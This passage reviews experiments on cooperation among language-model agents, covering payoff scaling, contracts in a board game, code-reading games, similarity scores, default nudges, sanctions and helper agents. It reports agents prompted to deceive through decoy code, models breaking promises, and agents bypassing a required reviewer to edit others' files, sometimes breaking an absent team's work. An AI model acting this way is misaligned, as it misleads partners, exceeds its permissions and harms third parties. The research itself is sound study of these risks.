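Huynh, Duy-Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, found that multiplying every payoff by ten can change what language models do, even though it doesn't change which action is best or how patient an agent must be to cooperate. They had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play 1,800 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with penalties at 0.1, 1 and 10 times their normal size. A program matched each agent's moves to one of four known strategies. The share matched to constant defection fell from about 39 per cent at the lowest stakes to 18 per cent at the highest.

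An evolutionary model with the same payoffs gave the opposite result, with constant defection reaching about 97 per cent at the highest stakes. In such a model, making payoffs ten times larger has the same effect as making selection ten times stronger. Huynh and colleagues attribute the language models' behaviour partly to training that rewards helpful answers and partly to human examples in the training data.

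The effect of the stakes varied across models, and Mistral Large barely responded to them. In a second experiment with three small open models and a wider range of stakes, cooperation peaked at intermediate stakes and in some cases fell again when penalties were 100 or 1,000 times their normal size. The models also had nothing real to lose, so they may have been reacting to how the numbers looked. For example, a penalty of 0.2 may make the game seem more trivial than a penalty of 20 does.

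The language of the prompt mattered about as much as the choice of model. In the main experiment, the share of constant defectors ranged from 22 per cent in English to 30 per cent in Arabic, and from 19 per cent for Claude to 32 per cent for GPT-4o. Among the small models, the share ranged from 10 per cent in Vietnamese to 34 per cent in Arabic. Native speakers translated the prompts and checked that the meaning was the same. The experiment gave agents cooperative or selfish personalities and told them when the game would end, so these percentages don't describe how the models behave by default.

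### Cooperating with similar agents

Tewolde describes a follow-up to CoopEval called *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, in which agents receive a score for how similar they are to their partner. If two agents tend to make the same choice, each has some reason to expect that the other will cooperate if it does. Cooperation generally rose with the reported similarity, but it changed little when the score came from random controls rather than meaningful tests of how the agents make decisions. Agents also tended to overestimate their similarity to other models.

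In theory, a similarity score deters defection because it falls when an agent becomes more inclined to defect. An arbitrary score doesn't fall in this way, so a platform or partner that could invent the score might persuade an agent to cooperate with a defector.

A false score might work even for an agent that is obviously a different model. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) tested seven frontier models and found that they cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy of themselves.

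## Language models that write contracts or read each other's code

An agent in CoopEval could write a contract by attaching a payment to each of a few labelled actions, and contracts scored 0.80 on average. Contracts are harder to write when agents depend on each other over many steps, because the agents have to work out in advance where they will need help. Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in Minecraft in *Mitigating generative agent social dilemmas* (2023), but those contracts left the agents little of this planning to do. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* introduces CT-Bench, a board game in which language models negotiate the terms themselves.

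### Promises on a small board

Two agents, Red and Blue, start in the top left corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the bottom right. The start and goal squares are green, and of the other 14, seven are red and seven are blue. Each time an agent enters a square, it gives up one chip of that square's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips. An agent that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and otherwise it gets nothing. If both take a shortest route, they score 140 points together.

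The benchmark has 80 boards. On 20 of them, each agent can finish alone. On another 20, each needs exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red can finish alone but Blue needs at least one red chip.

In the main version, agents can't hand over chips directly. Instead, one agent promises to pay for some of the other's later moves, usually in return for a similar promise. When the time comes, it decides again whether to pay. An agent loses 5 points by paying, so one that no longer needs its partner gains by refusing. Each agent's prompt included instructions to be selfish and to cooperate only if the agent would strictly benefit.

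The table shows how often six models from 2025 broke such promises when they played copies of themselves without a contract. It also gives their joint reward, as a share of the 140 points, with no contract and with a contract written as code.

| Model | Promises broken | Joint reward, no contract | Joint reward, code contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama Maverick | 13% | 0.97 | 0.96 |
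| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Llama Scout | 53% | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 0.52 | 0.82 |

Code contracts raised the average joint reward from 0.77 to 0.89, but nearly all of the gain came from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models. The other three models had done fairly well without contracts, and their rewards hardly changed.

Broken promises explain only part of the differences between models. Llama Scout broke more than half of its promises, yet without a contract it still did better than GPT-4.1, which broke fewer than a quarter. In another version of the game, where agents swapped chips on the spot, Scout traded more than twice as much as GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 therefore probably lost more from deals it never made than from deals that fell through.

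### Three ways to write the agreement

The agents negotiate before anyone moves, and if they don't agree within eight turns, they play without a contract. A separate model, Qwen-3-235B, acts as judge. The researchers compared three kinds of contract:

- In a code contract, the agents agree which squares each will pay for. The judge turns the terms into a list that a program can run, and both agents must accept the list. When an agent moves onto a listed square, the program takes the chip from its partner. A partner that has no such chip left gets a score of 0.
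- In a natural-language contract, the agents negotiate over the same terms, but the conversation itself is the contract. The judge rereads it at every move and decides whether it covers that move.
- In a points contract, each agent agrees to give its partner between 0 and 20 points if it reaches the goal. The program transfers the points at the end, but promises to pay for moves remain non-binding.

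Only the code contracts clearly helped. Average joint reward was about the same with points contracts (0.78) and natural-language contracts (0.75) as with no contract. On the boards where each agent needed the other, both agents reached the goal in 79 per cent of games with code contracts, 61 per cent with no contract and 46 per cent with natural-language contracts.

Natural-language and code contracts both covered about 2.6 squares per game, or 1.3 per agent, when each agent needed two. Most contracts therefore left a gap that the agents had to fill with further promises during play. Agents proposed 3.0 such promises per game and accepted 1.4 under code contracts, but proposed 1.4 and accepted 0.7 under natural-language contracts. Agents that declined to trade cited their contract as a reason 94 per cent of the time under natural-language contracts, compared with 74 per cent under code contracts.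 Agents with natural-language contracts seem to have treated a loose agreement as complete, while the short list of squares in a code contract may make a missing square easier to notice.

The judge is unlikely to be the cause. It wrongly approved only 3 of 1,155 moves. This figure excludes moves it wrongly refused, but when agents could swap chips on the spot, they made almost the same number of moves under both kinds of contract, and frequent wrongful refusals would have made those numbers differ.

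Writing a useful contract takes careful planning even on a board this small. In one negotiation between two GPT-4.1 agents, Red offered a red chip for a blue square. Blue corrected the mistake, then claimed that it could reach the goal alone by a longer route, which was impossible on that board. Red accepted the claim and added a green chip to its offer. The agents didn't arrive at a list that covered the squares they needed until the fourth message.

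When agents swap chips on the spot, there is no delay between a promise and its fulfilment, and a contract loses most of its benefit. Average joint reward in this version was 0.81 with no contract and 0.84 with a code contract. Most of the gain in the main version therefore probably comes from making promises reliable rather than from the planning that negotiation requires. Natural-language contracts did even more harm in the swapping version than in the main one, lowering joint reward from 0.93 to 0.64 on boards where each agent needed the other.

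Each model except GPT-4.1 played each board once under each kind of contract. GPT-4.1 played five times, and the ranking of the contracts stayed the same, though its completion rate with natural-language contracts varied by about 10 percentage points. The gap between code and natural language is too large for that much noise to explain, but small differences between individual models may just be noise.

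### Who gained on unequal boards

On the 40 boards where only Blue needed help, code contracts raised Blue's average reward by 68 per cent and did not significantly change Red's. Red could charge for its help, but in 49 per cent of these contracts each agent paid for the same number of squares. On these boards, both agents did better than if they had played alone in 6 per cent of games with code contracts, 10 per cent with points contracts, and none without a contract.

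Red bargained harder when the agents negotiated directly over points. One GPT-4.1 agent first demanded all 20 of the points Blue would get for finishing, then settled for 18 and promised nothing in return. On 39 per cent of the unequal boards, only one agent was due any points from the other. GPT-4.1 agents playing Red negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points when the two sides could see each other's position, goal and chips, but only 5.1 when they couldn't. Seeing this information helps agents find a deal, but it also lets the stronger one work out how much it can demand.

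In the theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues, the agent that proposes a contract takes the whole gain. Here Red, which always spoke first, secured only about 60 per cent of the negotiated points on boards where neither agent had an advantage.

Points contracts gave agents a reason to help their partner finish, but not a strong one. On some boards, one agent controls both squares next to the goal and no longer needs its partner by the time the partner reaches them. Such agents broke 30 per cent of their promises at these squares without a contract and 21 per cent with a points contract.

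### Programs that read the other program

Two agents can cooperate without a contract if each submits a program that reads the other's and cooperates only when that is safe. Tennenholtz's program equilibrium assumes that someone writes such programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can write them.

The researchers first tested whether models could understand a strategy from its code. A model read the code of one of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and replaced the names of the strategies, and 84 per cent of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a random string, so it wasn't just recognising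 famous strategies by name. Models were less accurate on strategies that use randomness.

This question is easier than the one a player faces, which is what the opponent's program will do against the player's own. A program that always cooperates with a cooperator may still exploit other partners.

The main experiment had ten stages. At each stage, two copies of the model Kimi-K2 each wrote a program, and the programs played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in Pal and colleagues' study. Before writing a new program, each copy received its opponent's previous program and the full history of play. The programs also received each other's current code while they ran, so they could analyse it automatically. The researchers repeated the experiment with the Coin Game, where an agent gains 1 for collecting any coin on a grid, but its opponent loses 2 if the coin was the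 opponent's colour.

Each model had one of three instructions. Payoff maximisers only had to maximise their score. Cooperative agents had to do so without manipulating or harming the opponent, but could defend themselves. Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent, including through the way they wrote their code.

All three types generally did best when paired with a cooperative agent. The other two types exploited cooperative agents only moderately, and deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. According to GPT-4o's classification of the programs, cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program and sometimes copied its logic. Deceptive agents tried to exploit weaknesses most often and were the only type that regularly used feints.

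One deceptive agent in the Coin Game wrote a plan to predict its opponent's next move and hide this behind a decoy function and a comment describing the code as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The program it then wrote contained neither the decoy nor the comment, so anyone reading the code could see the prediction step.

The programs analysed the opponent's code most at the first stage and much less afterwards, when the models instead rewrote their own programs in response to what they had seen. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, which needs planning on a grid, they became more complex for most of the experiment.

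The cooperation in these games is only weak evidence for program equilibrium, because each stage was a repeated game, in which a program can reward cooperation by playing tit-for-tat without reading any code. A one-shot game at each stage would show whether the models can cooperate just by reading each other's code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used replicator dynamics to simulate selection among the three types. Payoff maximisers took over completely in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents. These labels describe the agents' instructions, so a deceptive agent may still cooperate often. As in CoopEval's simulation, no new type could enter the population.

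A smaller experiment looked at the weakness of programs that cooperate only with exact copies. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs meant to cooperate with opponents whose code was similar to their own. Over ten runs of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated 85.5 per cent of the time, although their code differed. But the similarity check may have contributed little, because the prompt also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on strategies such as tit-for-tat, and there were no hostile opponents.

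### Telling a model how similar its partner is

Agents may not need to read code if they have a reliable score for how similar they are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* gives an example in which each owner submits a policy that cooperates if its reported difference from the other policy is no higher than its own threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy.

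If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. If A's owner lowers its threshold to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1. A then cooperates 80 per cent of the time and B 90 per cent. With the standard payoffs, A gains 0.2 from its own defections and loses 0.2 from B's, so its owner has no reason to make the change. If cooperation were worth more to the partner, the change would leave A worse off.

Ordinary learning didn't find such policies. Learners that started with random policies usually ended up defecting against each other. Policies that had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and to defect against random opponents reached partial cooperation.

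In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had language models play the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. They told each model how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, for example 70 per cent. Unlike the score in the threshold example, this score is fixed before the model chooses, so defecting can't change it.

Whether to cooperate then depends on a dispute in decision theory. Under causal decision theory, only a choice's effects matter. Since the model's choice doesn't affect its partner's, defection remains dominant even at 100 per cent similarity. Under evidential decision theory, the choice also matters as evidence of what a similar agent will do. If the partner makes the same choice with probability s and otherwise defects, cooperating yields 2s on average and defecting yields 1, so cooperating is better when s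 is above 1/2.

Most of the models behaved roughly as this second calculation suggests. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost always. Six of the nine models cooperated more as the score rose. They always defected at 0 per cent, reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, usually because it reasoned that defection was the dominant strategy. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80 per cent but never at 100 per cent. GPT-4o mixed the two actions throughout.

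Changes to the payoffs also had the predicted effect. The threshold falls to 1/5 if mutual cooperation yields 5 and a lone defector gets 6, and to 1/10 if those payoffs are 10 and 11. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 reached nearly full cooperation at scores between 10 and 30 per cent. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 made little difference, unlike in the repeated games of Huynh and colleagues.

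Other results fit the calculation less well. When the prompt described the agents as a given percentage "different" instead of "similar", Claude always defected and Gemma cooperated only at zero difference. In a three-player public goods game, where the threshold is again 1/2, DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42 per cent of the time.

### Where the score comes from

A score is a good reason to cooperate only if it helps predict the partner's choice. Kundu and colleagues told the models that the score came from one of ten tests, ranging from earlier choices in the same game to coin tosses. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised the random scores as noise, but when such a score was 100 per cent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent.

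The researchers then calculated real similarity scores for pairs drawn from five models. One method measured how often two models gave the same answer. In the other, each model saw its partner's answers and explanations and judged how similar they were to its own thinking. The table shows the share of cooperative moves when the models played using these scores.

| Test behind the score | Score from matching answers | Score from the models' own judgement |
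|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Personality questions | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Decision-theory problems | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.02 | 0.62 |

The models often gave different answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, so their measured similarity was low and they defected. When the models judged similarity themselves, they still found each other similar. The decision-theory problems are probably the most relevant of the four tests, since they directly concern choices of this kind, but similarity scores based on matching answers to them led to less cooperation than scores based on personality questions. A platform could therefore raise cooperation by choosing a test on which models tend to agree, whether or not the test predicts how they will play.

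Kundu and colleagues rank the best scores from matching answers second among CoopEval's mechanisms, just above mediators, but this ranking compares a result from the prisoner's dilemma with averages over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, contracts, mediators and repetition all scored above 0.73, though with different models.

Similarity between the models themselves may also matter. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) studied 276 pairs of language models in eight games. Pairs with more similar internal representations cooperated more, but their work was less novel and creative.

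### What each approach asks of the agents

| Approach | What the agent must do well | What has to be guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Contract written as code | Foresee where it will need help | Somebody can see the moves and transfer the chips |
| Program that reads code | Predict how an unfamiliar program will treat its own | The program on show is the one that runs |
| Similarity score | Judge whether the score predicts the partner's choice | Nobody has invented or manipulated the score |

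These demands matter most when the partner is unreliable. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* tested this by pairing GPT-4.1 with Qwen-3-30B on the 20 boards where each needed the other. When Qwen moved first and there was no contract, GPT-4.1 kept 34 of its 43 promises and Qwen kept 6 of 102. Qwen averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. With a code contract, Qwen averaged 65.2 and GPT-4.1 averaged 48.5. With a points contract, GPT-4.1 averaged only 3.9, because the contract didn't require Qwen to pay for any moves.

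A code contract therefore protected GPT-4.1 from Qwen, which almost never kept its promises, and GPT-4.1 didn't have to predict what Qwen would do. The contract worked because a program moved the chips. If Qwen could have refused the transfer, it could have broken the contract as easily as a promise.

A model that reads code has to find the danger itself. It may succeed if the program is short, especially if the deception is as clumsy as in the Coin Game example. But the comprehension test suggests that strong models misjudge roughly one program in eight, even when the question is simple and the programs weren't written to deceive them. An opponent that can write many programs could search for one that they misread.

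A similarity score offers the least protection. GPT-5.4 mini defected regardless of the score, even though the models scored at least 62 per cent for similarity on every test except Humanity's Last Exam with matching answers. A partner that cooperates with GPT-5.4 mini because of a high score gets 0, and GPT-5.4 mini gets 3.

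## Language models given defaults, stated norms or a choice of sanctions

An agent can accept a prefilled default by leaving it unchanged, whereas a contract or a readable program requires more of the agent. A default can't change the best move in a one-shot dilemma, but language models don't always choose that move, and researchers have begun to measure how much more often models choose an option when it is preselected.

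### Prefilled defaults in two group games

Montero-Porras and colleagues tested seven models on two four-player games in which each player chooses once. In the extraction game, each player takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource. Each token is worth 2.3 points minus 0.025 for every token the group takes. If everyone takes 11, each player gets about 13 points. If everyone takes 18, which is close to the equilibrium, each gets 9, and if everyone takes 23, the tokens are worthless. In the contribution game, each player gives between 0 and 30 tokens towards a group target of 60, and players lose what they gave if the group misses the target.

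Neither game is a prisoner's dilemma, because the best choice depends on what the others do. In the extraction game, a player does best by taking 29 or 30 tokens if the others take 11 each, but only 19 if they take 18 each. In the contribution game, no choice beats giving 15 if the others give 15 each. No published experiment seems to have tested a prefilled default on language models in the prisoner's dilemma.

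The researchers added a line to the prompt with a number already filled in, followed by one of four sentences about it. They then read off the probability that the model gave to each possible answer. Their measure, net pull, is

probability of choosing the number when it is prefilled − probability of choosing it without a default.

If a model chooses 18 with probability 0.3 when no number is prefilled and 0.9 when 18 is prefilled, the net pull is 0.6. The table gives the net pull averaged over all models and prefilled numbers.

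| How the prompt presented the number | Extraction game | Contribution game |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected, but the agent can change it | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Prefilled, and the agent may keep it or choose another | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Shown by default, but the agent should select whatever it prefers | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Suggested by the system, but the agent should choose its preferred number | 0.70 | 0.32 |

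Some models also accepted harmful defaults. One default in the extraction game was 26, which would leave everyone with nothing if all four players chose it. GPT-5.1 chose it with a probability of at least 0.92 under every wording. Other models' choices depended on a single sentence in the prompt. Qwen3.5-9B chose 26 with probability 0.27 when the number was described as preselected, 0.90 when it was described as prefilled, and 0 when the prompt included an invitation to select whatever the model preferred. Llama 3.3 almost never chose 26. When the default was 18, it was nearly certain to choose that number under three of the wordings, but it never did so under the wording that invited it to select whatever it preferred.

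The permissive wording weakened cooperative defaults as much as harmful ones, so a designer can't use it to weaken only the harmful ones. A model's response in one game also doesn't predict its response in another. With the "preselected" wording, GPT-5.4 had an average net pull of about 0.6 in the extraction game and almost none in the contribution game, while Llama 3.3 responded much more in the contribution game.

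Defaults had less pull when the models could choose only 0, 15 or 30, so they may also have less pull in a prisoner's dilemma, which has just two actions. But defaults had more pull when they conflicted with a model's usual choice, as a cooperative default would for the many models that defect in one-shot games. In the extraction game, net pull averaged 0.58 for conflicting defaults and 0.25 for those that matched the model's usual choice. Part of this gap arises because a default can't add much probability to a number the model would probably have chosen anyway.

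The researchers also switched reasoning off to read the probabilities directly, so the models had no chance to calculate that another number would earn them more.

### Does reasoning weaken a default?

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, compared 14 models with people in a game where players choose a basket of prizes. The contents are hidden at first, and players pay to reveal each item before choosing. In some rounds, the program offered one basket as the default. People chose that basket 51 per cent of the time when it was not the default and 88 per cent when it was. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini chose the default every time. Stronger reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose it about as often as people did.

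The amount of reasoning also mattered within a single model. GPT-5 followed the default 99 per cent of the time at minimal reasoning effort, but at medium effort it did so less often than people did. Low effort cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal effort, and medium effort about 100 times as much. A firm that turns reasoning down to save money may therefore make its agents easier to steer.

Following the default was usually sensible in this game. The default raised people's average earnings from 161 to 175 points, and nearly all the models earned between 175 and 179 with it. But good earnings don't show that a model judged the default on its merits. An earlier version of the study, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), found that most of the models tested also readily accepted the default when another basket was better.

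Newer models still respond to defaults in a more realistic setting. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, had six models buy groceries through a simulated shop's web page. The agents chose a given product 50 per cent of the time when nothing favoured it. When the page preselected it, they chose it 92 per cent of the time without reasoning and 86 per cent with high reasoning effort. The larger models accounted for most of this drop. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 84 to 48 per cent, about the rate expected by chance.

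But reasoning had the opposite effect when the page indicated that other shoppers preferred a product. Agents chose that product 96 per cent of the time without reasoning and 98 per cent with it. The rise was small and came mainly from the smaller models, but it suggests that reasoning doesn't reduce every kind of influence. Agents that reason might be more likely to keep a default if it is presented as the choice most other agents make than if it is merely preselected.

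Given these experiments, the net pull figures probably overstate how much a default would affect the same models if they could reason. The figures also don't account for the temptation to defect, because a shopping agent loses no points by keeping the preselected product.

### Defaults in experiments with people

People sometimes follow a default even when changing it takes no effort. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give to another. *Default pull* (2012) describes a version in which one option was already selected on the computer screen, apparently by accident. Changing the preselected option could shift the average gift by 17 per cent of the total sum, and the design ruled out inattention and the effort of switching as explanations.

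Part of the reason may be that people treat a default as advice. *Default as advice* reports an online experiment in which 1,076 people in the Netherlands made hypothetical choices about their pension funds. Preselecting an option raised the share who chose it by 19 to 28 percentage points, but by only 11 to 22 points when the preselection did not imply a recommendation. The results for language models only partly fit this explanation. Compared with the "preselected" wording, calling the number a system suggestion increased its influence in the extraction game but reduced it in the contribution game.

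Evidence on how defaults affect people in social dilemmas is mixed. Montero-Porras and colleagues cite experiments in which cooperative defaults raised contributions to a public good, especially among people who scored low on a test of reflective thinking. Defaults had weaker and less consistent effects when the group had to reach a threshold. Altmann and co-authors found in a field experiment on a donation website that defaults led some people to give more and others to give less, so a generous default doesn't necessarily raise the total.

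Defaults can also affect what people see. In an experiment by Liu, Sonntag and Zizzo (2020), cooperation declined more slowly when the default was not to see others' contributions. Similarly, some language models cooperated more when they saw a shorter history of play.

The language models in the extraction game made only one choice, so there is no evidence on whether a default's effect on them would fade over later rounds, as it did with people. Even if the effect faded, a cooperative default could help at the start of a repeated game, because agents that reciprocate need some initial cooperation to respond to.

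### Choosing a group that can punish

Unlike defaults, sanctions change the payoffs, but someone has to give up some of their own payoff to impose them. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models would choose to join a group whose members can punish and reward one another, and whether they would then punish or reward others.

Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, each agent joined either a sanctioning institution or a sanction-free one, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that institution's pool. The pool grew by 60 per cent and the institution's members shared it equally. Members of the sanctioning institution then received another 20 tokens to keep or spend on each other. A token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and a token spent on punishment took 3 from its target. If everyone in this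 institution contributed everything and nobody used sanctions, each agent ended the round with 52 tokens. If nobody contributed or used sanctions, each ended with 40.

When all seven agents are in the same institution, a contributor gets back about 0.23 of each token it gives. An agent that keeps all 20 tokens while the others contribute therefore gains about 15.4. If each of the other six spends 1 token on punishment, the free-rider loses 18, which is enough to make free-riding unprofitable. To deter it with rewards instead, the group would have to give each contributor about 16 tokens. Those rewards cancel out if everyone gives and receives equally, but they have to continue in every round, whereas a credible threat of punishment requires no spending while everyone contributes.

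| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning institution | Contributed 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
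| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

The four models without built-in reasoning contributed more than any of the reasoning models and almost never free-rode. In the human experiment that the researchers based the game on, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average and 93 per cent ended up in the sanctioning institution. People used 1.66 punishments for every reward, while all the language models used more rewards than punishments. GPT-4o's groups cooperated fairly well without punishing anyone, so the possibility of sanctions may have mattered more than their use. Or GPT-4o may simply tend to contribute, as it also did in games without sanctions.

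At medium reasoning effort, o3-mini always joined the sanctioning institution but usually kept contributing about half its tokens. At high effort, its average contribution would have given each agent about 47.5 tokens per round without punishment, but the agents actually earned 37, less than they would have earned if nobody had ever contributed. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so punishment probably accounts for most of the loss.

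The evidence that reasoning causes free-riding, as the study's title claims, is weaker than it first appears from the table. Within o3-mini, more reasoning went with higher average contributions, although free-riding was also most common at the highest reasoning setting. Models that differ in reasoning also differ in training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning. The results for o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini come from one run each. All these models are at least a year and a half old, and Tewolde and colleagues later found that newer models mostly defected in one-shot games with or without reasoning.

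The models' stated reasons matched their behaviour. Agents in groups where cooperation grew appealed to the common good far more often, while agents in groups where it collapsed more often cited free-riding or the Nash equilibrium. An agent that reasons from the payoffs of a single round will conclude that it should keep its tokens and leave the punishing to others. Whether an agent considers later rounds may matter more than how long it reasons.

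### Punishing those who fail to punish

To stop members from leaving punishment to others, a group can also punish those who fail to punish. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called this kind of rule a metanorm. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which language-model agents evolved metanorms. But in two of ten runs with agents prompted to be very bold and vengeful, nearly all the agents cheated, and they punished those who had punished cheating. Horiguchi and colleagues suggest that the agents saw these punishers as disturbing the peace.

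Punishment can protect a bad rule as well as a good one. Anagnou and Salge cite theoretical work showing that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group, whatever its other effects. A metanorm strengthens whichever rule the group already enforces, so a designer who adds one before the agents have settled on cooperation risks stabilising defection.

Sanctions also work only if they affect something that influences the agent's decisions. In most experiments, researchers provide this by telling the agent about points and how to earn them. A purchasing agent told to get a good deal may have no score, and its response to a fine would then depend on its training and how it interprets the instruction. Anagnou and Salge warn that a language model might apologise for breaking a rule and promise to do better without changing what it does. They propose measuring its later actions and checking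 whether harsher sanctions change them or only the apology.

Under one definition, a pattern of behaviour is a norm if the group's reactions keep it going and similar groups could have settled on a different one. This excludes a rule that agents follow only because it is in their prompt. To test the first condition, a researcher can take away the agents' means of rewarding and punishing each other and see whether the pattern disappears. Rules in prompts are much easier to introduce than such norms because the operator doesn't have to wait for a group to develop them.

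### Help that harms somebody else

A prompt could include a simple rule such as "help other agents unless they give you a reason not to". Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, provide the main evidence against making such a rule unconditional. They gave two agents separate tasks in a shared software project. Each agent owned some of the files, and its changes to any other file had to go through a reviewer. The reviewer was unavailable for most of the experiment, so one agent could finish its task only if the other changed a file for it without review. The researchers called this a favour.

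The agents had instructions to use the reviewer and no instructions to help each other. They shared no reward, and only one of them ever needed help, so the helper couldn't expect anything in return. Across four recent models, agents still did favours on 47 per cent of tasks. In about half of these cases, the owner of the file acted without a direct request. In a second set of tests, based on real software projects, the figure was 70 per cent.

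Some tasks were traps, in which the obvious change would break the work of an absent third team. A safe alternative always existed, but 44 per cent of the favours on these tasks harmed the absent team. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did favours on about 29 per cent of tasks, and at most 1.4 per cent of its favours on trap tasks caused harm. For the other three models, the harm rate ranged from 25 to 75 per cent, depending on the model and the tasks it had seen before the reviewer became unavailable.

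Unconditional cooperation works well between two cooperators in the standard example partly because nobody else has a payoff. In the software project, the two agents cooperated with each other but left somebody outside the exchange worse off. These favours would count as successes in a cooperation rate that covers only the two agents.

Agents helped less when they had fewer turns. In tests with GPT-6-Luna, helpers did favours on 86 per cent of tasks when they had 15 turns, on 43 per cent when they had eight, and on none when they had four. Adding a one-sentence instruction to help if possible raised the four-turn rate to 87 per cent. Of these experiments, this is the closest to a stated default-cooperation rule.

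### Limiting what a helper may do

A norm can also restrict help, but it has to apply to the right agent. Choudhury and colleagues compared two additional instructions in runs with GPT-6-Luna.

| Added instruction | Tasks with a favour | Harmful favours on trap tasks | Tasks the requester completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 45% | 86% |
| Send requests only to the reviewer | 61% | 44% | 61% |
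| Do only your own task | 0% | No favours | 0% |

The instruction about requests stopped agents from asking each other for help directly, but owners could still read requests to the reviewer in a shared channel and often acted on them. When the researchers removed the channel, favours fell to 20 per cent of tasks, and a third of the favours on trap tasks still caused harm. The instruction to do only one's own task applied to the helper, the agent able to make the change, and it eliminated favours. Helpers still completed all their own tasks.

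This is a good reply to the objection, because it shows that a stated norm can limit the scope of cooperation. An agent could cooperate by default on anything within its own task and refuse to go beyond it. But this limit rules out harmless favours as well as harmful ones, and agents that needed help could not finish while the reviewer was away. This problem would be much smaller with a reliable reviewer, since useful changes could still go through.

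Other measures preserved more of the help. On a set of tasks that all contained traps, agents did favours in 77.5 per cent of tasks and 44 per cent of those favours caused harm, so about 34 per cent of all tasks ended with harm to the absent team. A penalty for harmful favours reduced this to about 17 per cent, but also made agents slightly less willing to help. Telling agents which earlier change had broken something reduced it to about 18 per cent, while favours rose to 87 per cent. A team whose work breaks on about one task in six would probably still want a stricter rule.

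Choudhury and colleagues also describe a compromise they haven't tested. Agents could act freely within their own tasks, but could help outside them only after a check showed that the change would harm nobody else. This guarantee depends on the check, which would have to cover every affected party, including those the agents don't know about.

The result for the own-task norm comes from 20 runs with one model and depends on agents obeying an instruction that carries no penalty. Those agents had already been told to use the reviewer, and they ignored that instruction's purpose whenever they did a favour. An operator could instead prevent violations by giving each agent permission to change only the files its current task requires. That would also stop an agent that misread the norm or decided that helping was more important.

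## Simulated markets and societies of agents

File permissions block a forbidden change, while a fine comes after the damage. A large enough fine can work as well as a block in a one-shot game, but over many rounds somebody has to notice, report and prove each violation, then collect the penalty. Researchers have tested how well this works by placing language-model agents in simulated markets and societies with different kinds of enforcement.

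### Eight sets of rules for one market

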